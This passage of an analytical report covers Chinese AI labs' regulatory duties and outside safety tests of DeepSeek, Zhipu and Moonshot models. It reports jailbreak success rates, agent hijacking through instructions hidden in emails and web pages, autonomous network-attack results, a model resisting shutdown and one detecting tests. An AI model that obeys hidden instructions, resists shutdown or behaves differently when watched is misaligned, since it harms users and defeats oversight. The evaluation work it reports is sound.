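A Chinese lab that, like Safe Superintelligence, offered no public service would therefore avoid most of these duties. They apply to DeepSeek because its neglected chatbot still has more than 120 million monthly users. If Liang had closed its consumer products in 2025, as he considered doing, DeepSeek would have had fewer users to protect and less content to control, but the rules could still have applied to its API.

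A lab has fewer duties when it releases weights than when it runs a service. If another company downloads a DeepSeek model and builds a chatbot for the Chinese public, that company becomes the provider and must follow the rules. Officials have so far allowed DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot to publish even their strongest models, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out.

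Ethics regulations from 2023 require companies that do sensitive AI research to have a review committee with at least seven members. DeepSeek's new committee has the same minimum size, so the company may have created it partly to comply with the law.

On the whole, a lab that avoids consumer products has fewer duties. The duties it escapes have little to do with the risks of AGI, such as a model that resists shutdown, which is as dangerous in a research cluster as in an app.

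Legal scholars have drafted laws that would close part of this gap. One, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would require developers as well as service providers to assess the risks of their products and arrange human supervision and audits. Another would create an AI regulator, set special duties for the makers of large general models and require licences for high-risk work, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Neither draft has legal force, and the government has preferred small changes to existing laws. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the government's revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new requirements.

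New limits on open-weight models may arrive sooner than a general law. Officials met AI companies in 2026 to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). In October the government proposed a narrower measure that would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restrict tools that find security flaws automatically. Concordia AI doesn't expect this measure to end the release of open-weight models. A wider licensing rule would affect DeepSeek even if it had no app, because anyone can download its models.

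### The danger that Liang didn't mention

ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up during Liang's four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026. In the 13 questions and answers that The Low Down translated, investors asked about chips, data, revenue and continual learning, but not about risks. These excerpts are consistent with ChinaTalk's account but can't confirm it, because The Low Down published only selections from a transcript it considered sensitive in places.

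Liang came closest to discussing safety when he talked about AI speeding up AI research, which he presented only as the fastest route to AGI. Many safety researchers worry about this speed-up because people would have less time to check each new model before it helped build the next.

Liang's remarks at an investor meeting are weak evidence of what he fears, and the audience chose the questions for the last hour. But he could have mentioned danger in his long talk before that. Anthropic discusses existential risks in its filing for investors, although US law requires such filings to describe risks.

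The way Chinese labs define AGI may be part of the reason. They generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. That definition makes unemployment a more obvious danger than an AI that escapes control. In Wuzhen in November 2025, DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli warned that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and said technology companies should help to protect society, Reuters reported.

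DeepSeek now goes further in writing. Its December policy cites growing evidence that the most advanced general models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), and lists loss of control as one of its four main concerns. Liang may have changed his mind since May, or he may already have held this view and seen no reason to raise it with investors. The policy could also be mainly the work of staff who deal with regulators and foreign customers.

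## What outside safety tests of their models found

Outside testers have examined whether the Chinese labs' models help people who want to do harm, whether an attacker can turn a model against its own user, how much damage the models could do in the wrong hands, and whether they repeat the Chinese government's views. The answers can differ for the same model, though news reports often merge them into one verdict on safety. For example, a model can refuse to write malware but still repeat propaganda, and one that refuses nothing may be too weak to do much harm.

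Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, did most of the testing. For each question, the table shows each lab's newest model with results published by either body.

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | V4 Pro, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
| Hijacking of agents | V4 Pro, July 2026 | Kimi K2.6, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
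| Dangerous capabilities | V4 Pro, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
| Political censorship | V3.1, September 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | – |

All three labs have released newer models since then.

CAISI has a possible conflict of interest. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls and put Zhipu on the Entity List. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". But in May 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published CAISI findings that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results.

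### Harmful requests

The best-known result dates from September 2025, when CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safety training. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

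The results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even a successful one might not have helped an attacker much.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it never refused. The tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and security teams do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards kept leading American models from helping, according to Axios. GLM-5.2 would presumably have been just as likely to help the intruder.

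SaferAI, a French nonprofit, got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on any of its cyber or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused requests that sounded malicious but accepted similar ones that didn't, which may explain the difference. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also describes the requests.

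GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count against a model's safeguards even if it wouldn't help a terrorist.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In UK AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused tasks, but not often enough to hinder the testing.

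In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, while the American models kept the filters the public gets. This comparison is fair for someone who downloads a model, but it may underestimate the protection on Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own service.

### Hijacked agents

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. CAISI calls this agent hijacking when the instructions lead the agent to do something harmful, such as sending out its user's private data. The victim is the user, so the risk matters even to a company that would never misuse a model.

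In the September 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tested it in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, hiding attacks in each of the three kinds of data to try to make it carry out four malicious goals. For each combination, the testers used the best of 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. They then used software that kept improving its attacks against the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, but not as long as the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious goal and one place to hide the attack,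 so the ranking is tentative.

A weak model can look secure in a test like this because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions. That probably doesn't explain GLM-5.2's result, since CAISI considered it the most capable open-weight model of its time. The result is therefore good evidence that a Chinese open-weight model can resist ordinary hijacking attempts, though it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the weakness that CAISI found in R1-0528.

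### How much damage the models could do

Both government bodies put GLM-5.2's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Their agreement makes it less likely that American interests distorted CAISI's result.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest a specialist with more than ten years' experience. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. When longer simulated attacks were included, GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed models. The gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

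Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint British and American hacking test, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far a model gets towards a full exploit. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved this kind of exploit on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

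Testers also had K3 and GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 probably did less than half the work.

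But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The single success matters more than the average because an attacker can run a downloaded model repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the labs' own prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro made less progress on this network than GLM-5.2 did.

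A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no security staff and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network.

The two bodies switched off the outer filters on the American models to measure their full ability. The public can't do that, so the results overstate how much more help a criminal could get from an American model than from K3.

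Zhipu's models looked much closer to the frontier in other tests. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu itself reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Chinese models therefore seem closest to American ones at finding flaws and further behind at exploiting them, which slightly favours defenders, though that advantage may not last. UK AISI warned that it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

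Most of these tests are about hacking, but Concordia AI's monitoring platform also covers biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It began in 2025 with 15 developers from around the world, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Its risk index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a lab's risk score can rise even if its safeguards don't change. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that risk indices had increased several-fold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests could explain part of the rise.

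Besides its paid assessment for DeepSeek, Concordia AI has written guidance with Zhipu, so it has ties to two of the labs it judges.

### Political censorship

In the September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI listed this as a shortcoming alongside vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaks. It is a different kind of problem, because censorship can make a model mislead a student who asks about Chinese history but doesn't make it better at hacking.

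CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, political questions in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers matched. The Chinese answers matched about 26%, similar to R1-0528. The English answers matched 7%, and the Spanish and Arabic answers matched very few. CAISI had added questions since September, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

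The difference between languages suggests that Moonshot trained the model to satisfy Chinese rules when answering in Chinese, or that the model learned the party's views from Chinese text. CAISI's test can't distinguish between these explanations. But a developer who tries only a few questions in English could easily miss the problem and build it into a product for Chinese speakers.

CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship results, so the evidence on censorship is much older than the evidence on hacking.

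### DeepSeek's own safety tests

DeepSeek published its own safety results for R1 in September 2025, with the *Nature* paper by Guo and colleagues. It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and as superior with the "risk control system" that screened conversations on DeepSeek's own service. The company acknowledged that jailbreaks could draw dangerous content out of R1 and that people could weaken its protections by training it further.

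This result doesn't directly contradict CAISI's 94%, though it sounds much better, because CAISI tested a later version of R1 under a jailbreak, while DeepSeek's overall rating also covered ordinary requests. DeepSeek's best rating depends on a filter that people who download the model don't get. The comparison with GPT-4o was also out of date, because that model was 16 months old when the paper appeared and CAISI was using GPT-5.

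DeepSeek had an interest in a good result. Peer reviewers could question its methods, but they don't normally repeat such tests. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, tested DeepSeek's website, where the risk control system was presumably running. Its researchers got past the safeguards in about five minutes. By comparison, UK AISI needed up to seven hours for some of the models it tested. The China Media Project's check was small and unsystematic, but it casts doubt on DeepSeek's "superior" rating.

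A newer audit of Kimi K3 also shows how much the set-up matters. Anzen Research, an independent safety auditor, tested K3 in two configurations in August 2026. K3's scores for misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between the two, and some refusals came from the company hosting the model rather than from the model. K3 also nearly always detected that it was being tested, so it may behave differently with real users. The refusal rates in this section cannot rule out the same for the other models. Anzen Research published all its logs and settings, so others can check its work.

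### What changes when anyone can download the model

Open weights made much of this scrutiny possible. CAISI didn't need Zhipu's permission to test GLM-5.2, and Zhipu couldn't quietly change the model between tests. Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations, which they can't do through an API.

The same access weakens the safeguards. A lab that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its filters and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for the copies that others run. Because people can also remove a model's refusals, CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Good scores still matter for ordinary users, but they are weak evidence that a model would resist determined attackers.

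Zhipu accepts most of this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide for open-weight developers that it wrote with Concordia AI. The guide warns that one person can strip out a model's protections and pass the altered copy to many others. Even harmless extra training can weaken the safeguards, and a lab can't make everyone install a corrected version. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to set stricter limits before release than closed labs need. The guide doesn't commit Zhipu to a particular limit for GLM.

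Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest models require a lot of hardware and expertise to run, which stops many amateurs from using them. This is true of Kimi K3, but criminals can rent chips, and smaller models keep improving.

The guide leaves out loss of control because it found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. But a lab can't recall an openly released model if it turns out to resist being shut down, as V4 Pro did in Concordia AI's assessment.

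Zhipu's public defence is that openness helps defenders. When it announced GLM-5.3, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found more than 1,000 critical or high-severity flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, similarly argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can.

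Delangue and Papadatos are partly arguing about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use GLM-5.2 during an attack, whereas a hospital depends on others to fix its software and may take months to install the fix. The four to seven months that UK AISI measured are useful to technology companies but may be too short for hospitals. A two-week delay like Zhipu's helps hospitals even less.

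*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it would benefit from limits on open models.

There is little public evidence of actual harm from the three labs' models. In August 2026 the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but Axios didn't name the underlying model when it reported the finding.

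The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, so it could estimate how much of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu can't make the same estimate for downloaded copies of their models. An attack using one of these models would normally come to light only if the victim or an investigator identified the model afterwards.
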